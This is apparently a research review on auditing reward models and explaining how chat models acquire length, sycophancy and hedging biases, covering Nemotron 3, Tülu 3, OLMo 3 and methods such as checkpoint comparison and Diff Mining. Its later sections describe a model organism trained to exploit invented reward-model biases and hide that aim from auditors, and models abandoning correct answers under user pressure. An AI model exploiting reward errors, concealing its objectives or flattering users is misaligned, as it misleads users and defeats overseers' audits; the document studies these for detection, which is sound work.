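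A single open reward model is a poor substitute for the whole reward on math or coding, where programs can check answers. It should be a closer match in ordinary conversation, where no program can check whether a reply is too flattering or too long. Even there, special-purpose rewards can matter, such as OpenAI's reward for goblins, which no public reward model would have revealed.

The move to generative reward models also changes which open model makes the best stand-in. Many of these models read two answers side by side, as did the chat models that Bharadwaj and colleagues used as judges. Those judges favoured flattery when the scoring reward models did not. If a laboratory now uses a generative reward model, an audit of an older scoring model could miss a bias towards sycophancy.

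The results of training are still hard to predict with generative reward models. *R-Align* (2026) compared two of them, Qwen3-14B and RRM-32B, that had similar accuracy on standard benchmarks, by using each to train the same Qwen3 8B model. Rewards rose steadily in both runs, but the chat model kept improving with Qwen3-14B and became much worse with RRM-32B.

The length of training matters too. In one experiment in *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models* (2026), a chat model reached a rating of 803 and then fell to 501 as training on the same reward model continued. An outsider would therefore need to know when the laboratory stopped training.

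### Chat models whose rewards are public

Some chat models need no stand-in because their developers published the reward. Tülu 3 comes with its training recipe and data, but its preference stage used direct preference optimisation, and its final stage used checkable problems. Neither stage took its reward from a separate preference reward model, so auditing such a model would not show what the training rewarded. A researcher can instead estimate the reward implied by the preference stage by comparing the published models from before and after it.

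NVIDIA's Nemotron 3 family is a more direct case. FriendliAI, a company that hosts open models, reproduces the model card for the reward model that NVIDIA used to train Nemotron 3 Nano. Its *Qwen3 Nemotron 235B A22B GenRM 2603* (2026) describes the reward model for Nemotron 3 Super, which came out in March 2026, and another card (FriendliAI, 2026) describes the one for Nemotron 3 Ultra, which followed in June.

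*Nemotron 3 Nano* (2025) describes how the first of these works. NVIDIA trained a large Qwen3 model to predict human ratings, using public preference data and some synthetic safety data. The resulting reward model reads two answers, reasons about their strengths and weaknesses, and scores each for helpfulness from 1 to 5. It also ranks the pair, and NVIDIA uses the ranking to break ties. During chat training, Nemotron generated 16 answers to each prompt. The reward model compared each answer with the next, and the last with the first, reading each pair in both orders. Each answer's base reward was its average score.

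NVIDIA then adjusted these rewards for length. For an answer of length ℓ, in a group whose shortest and longest answers have lengths ℓmin and ℓmax,

w = 1 − (ℓ − ℓmin) / (ℓmax − ℓmin)

adjusted reward = base reward + 0.5 × (w − average w in the group)

The shortest answer has w = 1 and the longest has w = 0, so the shortest always gains half a point on the longest, whether they differ by ten tokens or a thousand. If the shortest answer's base reward also falls in roughly the top fifth of its group, it gets another half point. NVIDIA applied the same adjustments separately to the model's reasoning, which accounted for most of the growth in length, and reports that verbosity fell by 30% during training with no loss of accuracy.

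An auditor who tested only the published reward model would miss this preference for brevity, because it comes from the formula applied afterwards. *Nemotron-Cascade 2* (2026) used the same kind of reward model and the same length adjustments. For Nemotron 3 Super, NVIDIA trained a reward model that follows written principles and used those principles to guide the chat model on subjects such as safety (*Nemotron 3 Super*, 2026). An audit of that reward model would need the same principles, since different ones could change its scores.

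Nemotron 3 Nano also shows that a developer can use a reward model from another lineage. NVIDIA pretrained the chat model itself but started the reward model from a Qwen3 model. The mismatch may have mattered less than in the Tülu experiments because NVIDIA used the same prompts for both models and fine-tuned the chat model partly on answers from Qwen3 models, including the one the reward model started from.

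That overlap complicates any comparison of biases. If Nemotron 3 Nano rarely hedged and its reward model gave hedged answers low scores, the chat model could have learned this from the reward or from imitating Qwen3's answers. The source of its refusal style would be similarly unclear, because NVIDIA's fine-tuning data already included several ways of declining unsafe requests. A public reward model shows what the laboratory rewarded, but a researcher would still have to compare the chat model before and after reward training to see what that training changed.

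None of the studies described here audits the reward used to train a released Nemotron 3 or Tülu 3 model and also measures length, sycophancy and hedging biases in that model. The closest is an experiment in *Nemotron-Cascade* (2025), which covers only length. NVIDIA trained reward models with 7 to 72 billion parameters and used the same recipe to train a 7B chat model with each. The chat model trained with the 7B reward model tended to raise its reward by writing longer outputs, while output length was much more stable with the 72B reward model.

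NVIDIA did not test the reward models on counterfactual pairs, so the experiment doesn't show whether an audit would have predicted the difference. The experiment suggests, however, that size matters when choosing a stand-in. The open reward models that Fein and colleagues audited have at most about 8 billion parameters, and a laboratory with a much larger private one could see response length grow less under the same training recipe.

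## Tests that could tell the explanations apart

A feature could reach a released chat model through exploitation, shared preference data or shared pretraining. A researcher can test these explanations by changing one part of training, keeping the rest the same and checking whether the feature changes. The table gives the expected result for each explanation, assuming it is the only cause.

| Test | Exploitation | Shared preference data | Shared pretraining |
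|---|---|---|---|
| Measure the feature at each training stage | It rises during reward training | It rises during preference training, with or without a separate reward model | It is already common in the base model and changes little |
| Optimise harder | It keeps rising after people stop preferring the results | It rises, and people go on preferring the results | It changes little |
| Swap the reward model, keep the starting policy | It follows each reward model's errors, even if both learned from the same labels | It follows the labels, so reward models trained on the same labels give similar rates | It changes little |
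| Swap the base model, keep the reward model | It rises from any base that sometimes produces it | It rises from any base that sometimes produces it | It follows the base model |
| Look for odd features that people neither like nor write | They can appear if the reward favours them | They are absent, apart from accidental patterns in the labels | They are absent |

Optimising harder can mean a smaller β, more training steps or more samples in best-of-N selection. Strong optimisation also amplifies preferences that people really have, so the feature's growth isn't informative by itself. Researchers need new human votes on the answers at each level of optimisation to see whether people still want more of the feature.

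Swapping the base model separates pretraining from the other two explanations, but it doesn't separate exploitation from shared data. Odd features such as triple spacing can do that, although the absence of such a feature is weak evidence against exploitation if the chat model never produced it for training to reinforce.

A developer may also want the feature. NVIDIA deliberately rewarded short answers, and a company could write friendly openers into its fine-tuning examples. *Don't Blame The Preferences* points out that developers tend to benefit from the extra engagement that sycophantic models attract, while users bear most of the risks. Measuring training stages or swapping rewards would give much the same results for a deliberately rewarded feature as for exploitation. Researchers can't infer intent from behaviour alone, so they would also need the developer's training recipe or written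 rules.

### A worked example

Suppose a researcher counts how many answers from each of three checkpoints of one model begin with flattery, such as praise for the question. The figures in this example are invented. The log-odds of a share p are ln[p/(1 − p)].

| Checkpoint | Answers with the opener | Log-odds | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 4% | −3.18 | |
| After supervised fine-tuning | 9% | −2.31 | +0.86 |
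| After reinforcement learning | 22% | −1.27 | +1.05 |

Log-odds are a fairer measure of the two rises than percentage points, which make the second (13) look much larger than the first (5). Reward training multiplies odds, so a given reward gap adds the same amount to the log-odds wherever the model started. Fine-tuning contributed 45% of the total rise in log-odds.

Pretraining can't be the whole explanation, because the opener became more than five times as common afterwards. Neither can reward training, since the base model already used the opener and fine-tuning more than doubled its share. The starting rate still matters, because if it had been 0.4%, the same two changes in log-odds would have raised it to only 2.6%.

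The last rise is consistent with both exploitation and faithful learning of raters' tastes. If the opener adds the same amount d to every answer's reward and training reaches the optimum, the log-odds of using the opener rise by d/β. With β = 0.1, the observed rise implies that d is 0.105. Under the Bradley-Terry formula, that difference in reward corresponds to a 52.6% chance that people prefer the answer with the opener.

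Raters may choose the answer with the opener 52.6% of the time, in which case the reward model is accurate. They may instead be evenly split, in which case the reward model is wrong by 0.105. The chat model uses the opener in 22% of its answers in either case.

Human votes on counterfactual pairs could help distinguish exploitation from faithful learning, but it would take about 1,400 pairs just to reduce the margin of error to 2.6 points. With weaker optimisation (β = 1), the same rise in the opener's use would require a reward lead of 1.05. If the scores were accurate, people would then choose the response with the opener 74% of the time, which a hundred pairs would be enough to check. Exploitation is therefore hardest to distinguish from faithful learning when training optimises strongly, because a tiny reward error can then produce a visible habit.

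### Sycophancy in public checkpoints

Outsiders can run the first test on the public checkpoints of Tülu 3 and OLMo 3, but the results depend heavily on how researchers measure the feature. In *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization*, Blank, Ying and colleagues (2026) asked models 1,000 multiple-choice questions that all of them could answer correctly. A user then challenged each answer with one of 11 replies, such as "Are you sure?" or a claim that an expert disagreed.

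OLMo 3 7B gave up its correct answer 12% of the time after fine-tuning and 32% after preference training. The rate then stayed about the same through the final stage of reinforcement learning. On the rebuttal test in *Don't Blame The Preferences*, preference training raised the same model's figure only from 60.5% to 63.8%.

The higher starting rate doesn't explain the difference, because the log-odds rose by 1.24 in the first study and 0.14 in the second. The second study used free-form math and medical questions and escalating rebuttals. Even small changes in wording matter, since Blank and colleagues found that every model gave way more often when the user named a particular wrong answer. Yao and colleagues report that in that situation, most chat-trained models dropped firmly held answers about as often as loosely held ones.

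In both studies, Tülu 3 8B became slightly less sycophantic under challenge during preference training. OLMo 3 and Tülu 3 were both trained with direct preference optimisation, so the method alone cannot explain OLMo 3's increase in sycophancy.

Blank and colleagues traced much of OLMo's sycophancy to its preference pairs. For about half of the pairs, the developers treated the answer from a large model, Qwen3-32B, as the winner and the answer from a tiny one, Qwen3-0.6B, as the loser, without asking anyone to compare them. For most of the rest, GPT-4.1 judged answers from a pool of 23 open models. Training only on the Qwen pairs produced a sycophancy rate of 35%. Swapping the winners and losers reduced the rate to 0.6%.

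This comes close to swapping the reward model under a fixed policy, since direct preference optimisation takes its implied reward from the pairs. The result also carried over to another model. When the researchers regenerated Tülu 3's pairs with the same two Qwen models, its sycophancy more than doubled instead of falling. Across 15 pairs of answer-writing models, the measure

ln(sycophancy rate of the winner's author / sycophancy rate of the loser's author)

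accounted for 76% of the variation in the trained models' rates. Qwen3-32B was 22.5 times as sycophantic as Qwen3-0.6B.

Almost none of the pairs show a model giving in to a user. Only 4% are conversations with more than one turn, and a search found 11 pairs in which the user corrects a fact. Claude Sonnet 5 judged that 5.9% of winning answers and 6.4% of losing ones agreed with the user's stance. When only one answer in a pair endorsed a false premise, that answer won 10.6% of the time.

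Removing the 60,000 pairs most closely linked to the behaviour barely reduced it. *Shaping & Monitoring Models through their Internal Representations* (2026) also looked for sycophancy in OLMo 3's preference data, using language-model judges and probes of the model's activations, and found almost none.

The shared-data explanation therefore has to cover more than shared human tastes. Nobody rated the Qwen pairs, and their text did not favour agreement, yet a model trained on them learned to give way. It apparently learned the general difference between a large Qwen model and a small one, and the large one gives way more often. Reading preference pairs for signs of a bias can completely miss a bias learned this way. These experiments trained chat models without a separate reward model, so they don't show whether an open reward model would learn the same tendency.

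*Don't Blame The Preferences* argues from an analysis of training data that fine-tuning matters more. The researchers found a direction in each model's activations that distinguishes agreeing with the user from disagreeing, then measured how strongly samples of the training data activated it. Fine-tuning and preference examples scored about the same on average in two of the three model families. But developers used about 7 times as many fine-tuning examples as preference examples for Tülu 3, 17 times as many for OLMo 3 and 43 times as many for SmolLM3. The four highest-scoring datasets in each family were also fine-tuning sets.

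However, the number of examples is a poor guide to their effect. In preference training, a model learns from the difference between two answers, and in all three families the winning answers scored higher on this direction than the losing ones. When Blank and colleagues fine-tuned OLMo on the winning answers alone, this reproduced less than half of the increase in sycophancy. Fine-tuning may still have given OLMo most of its sycophancy on other tests, but counting examples cannot show that.

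Huang and Cai come closest to the base-model test, but they did the reverse and compared several models trained in different ways from one base, OLMo 3 7B. Training it into the ordinary chat model made it less likely to abandon a verdict under pressure, while training it into the reasoning model made it more likely to do so. Both changes were modest, at about 15 percentage points or less.

The base model mattered more when developers skipped fine-tuning. For five OLMo models trained by reinforcement learning directly from the base, accounting for the base's behaviour removed 33 to 94% of the remaining error in predicting which questions they would yield on. For fine-tuned models, it removed at most 15%. Swapping base models should therefore have a larger effect when reward training starts directly from the base than when fine-tuning comes first.

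### A model with known biases

A researcher testing an ordinary chat model has no list of its actual biases to check the results against. Anthropic had such a list for the auditing exercise described in *Auditing language models for hidden objectives* (Marks et al., 2025), because it had trained the model to exploit 52 invented reward-model biases and to conceal that it was doing so. Four teams then tried to discover what was wrong with the model, and not all of them succeeded, even after tens of hours of work.

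Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues (2025), in *Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism*, built a public version from Llama 3.3 70B Instruct. They first trained it on synthetic documents that describe the 52 biases as if they were findings about real reward models. One of these biases is a preference for recipes that contain chocolate, even when chocolate is completely inappropriate.

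The researchers then had the model write several answers to each prompt. A classifier counted how many of the applicable biases had influenced each answer, and this count served as the reward. The researchers paired the two highest-scoring answers with the two lowest and trained the model on these pairs using direct preference optimisation. They kept five biases out of this stage by removing every example in which any of the five was relevant.

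Preference training made the model exploit both the biases it had practised exploiting and the five it had not. Fine-tuning on high-scoring answers alone carried over less well to those five. The researchers then trained the model to hide its aim. Before that stage, an automated interviewer could get it to talk about reward-model biases, but afterwards it almost never did.

Two other ways of questioning the model also stopped working. Having the model continue a conversation in the user's role had revealed information in 1.2% of samples from Anthropic's original model, and having it complete a description of an assistant that behaved strangely had done so in 11.4%.

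Sheshadri and colleagues had more success examining the model's internal features. They used a sparse autoencoder trained on the original Llama, which had not had the hidden training. One of the 20 features most active at the start of the assistant's turn also became active where the model applied a bias, for example when it added a needless decimal point or recommended a film. The same feature responded to the documents about the biases, but also to chemistry and other technical text. Nobody ran an auditing game on the replication, so we don't know whether a team would have recognised the feature's meaning.

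The five held-out biases complicate the test for odd features. No reward in the preference stage favoured them, so an outsider who found one in the model would be wrong to infer that its reward had favoured it. The model had been trained on documents describing the bias and had learned from other cases to do what reward models supposedly favour. This required documents written for the purpose and a reward for acting on them, so it may rarely happen in ordinary training.

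### Comparing two models' predictions

Kocher, West and colleagues (2026), in *Diff Mining*, tried to recover a model's training aims without asking it anything. They compare a model with an earlier version of itself on ordinary web text. At each position, both models give every possible next token v a raw score ℓ, from which they calculate its probability. The difference is

Δ(v) = ℓ(v) after training − ℓ(v) before training

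The method lists the tokens with the largest increases at each position, then ranks tokens by how often they appear in these lists. The researchers suggest listing 100 tokens at each of the first 30 positions in 1,000 texts. A token that becomes slightly more likely in many unrelated contexts can then stand out even if the model rarely writes it.

On the public copy of Anthropic's model, the highest-ranking tokens included "Kotlin", "chocolate", "atomic" and "decimal", and related to at least a third of the 52 biases. The tokens varied with the text used. Multilingual text brought up colour names, which matched a held-out bias about Spanish answers, and math problems brought up "odds", which matched a bias about how to express probabilities.

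Those matches are easier to recognise when the biases are already known. "Chocolate" made the list at 12.5% of positions, but "for" and "in" made it at more than 7%. An auditor who didn't know the biases would have to decide which of these words mattered. The auditor also couldn't tell from the token "Kotlin" that the bias was against a particular way of writing code in that programming language.

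The comparison covers everything that changed between the two versions, so "chocolate" may have risen because the model read documents about chocolate or because training rewarded it for adding chocolate to recipes. To separate these effects, a researcher could compare checkpoints from immediately before and after the preference stage. Doing the same for each stage of Tülu 3 or OLMo 3 would show which words that stage had made more likely.

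Diff Mining should work best for features with characteristic words. Kocher and colleagues applied it to a Llama model trained on DeepSeek R1's reasoning, and "Hmm", "Maybe" and "Perhaps" were among the top tokens, so it can detect some forms of hedging. Length and deference to a user's error have no such obvious words. The method also needs next-token scores from both versions of a model and a shared tokenizer, which rules out most commercial models.

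### Why a fixed set of answers is not enough

Researchers who correct a reward model often have it score a fixed set of answers before and after the correction. Lamparth and colleagues prove that these scores cannot show whether the correction removed a bias or moved it to another feature.

In an invented example, a reward model gives long answers a bonus of 1.1β, which roughly triples their odds at the optimum, and a correction removes the bonus. Two starting models each write long answers half the time and hedge half the time. Model A hedges long and short answers equally often, but model B hedges 80% of its long answers and only 20% of its short ones.

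| | Long answers, original reward | Long answers, corrected reward | Hedged answers, original reward | Hedged answers, corrected reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 75% | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| Model B | 75% | 50% | 65% | 50% |

The correction shortens both models' answers by the same amount, but it also makes model B hedge less. If those hedges were warranted, model B has become overconfident. No score on the fixed answers could have predicted this, because the two cases differ only in the starting model and share the same reward model, correction and audited answers.

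The proof uses the same idea with four starting models in a simplified mathematical setting. The correction improves the first model's answers without affecting any other spurious feature. It improves the second model's answers but shifts another spurious feature. It shifts another feature in the third model without improving the answers, and it makes the fourth model's answers worse without shifting any other feature. Every possible score on the audit set is the same in all four cases, even if the auditor knows the true quality of each answer. The theorem shows that such cases exist but doesn't establish how common they are.

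A second theorem shows that the auditor can tell the four outcomes apart by also measuring the true quality and other spurious features of answers from two trained policies, one optimised for the original reward and one for the corrected reward. In practice nobody can measure true quality perfectly, so researchers have to rely on checkable answers or careful human judgement.

Lamparth and colleagues surveyed 30 papers on reducing reward bias, and none reported enough to establish that a correction had worked without side effects. They also retested a published method that estimates how scores vary with length and subtracts the trend. It cut the average absolute correlation between score and length from 0.316 to 0.037 across answers to many prompts. Within individual prompts, however, all four of the newer reward models favoured shorter answers on general instructions after the correction,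 and in three of them the correlation was stronger than before.

An audit of a reward model without a trained policy does not show which features occur together in the starting model's answers. This limits what an outsider can infer from an open reward model, even if the laboratory's private one is identical.

Lamparth and colleagues recommend using the reward model for best-of-N selection or a short training run with at least two starting models from different lineages. Researchers would then report changes in length, confidence and sycophancy along with correctness. This test is affordable with open models, but it can miss a bias that moves to an unmeasured feature, or a change that leaves a feature's average the same.
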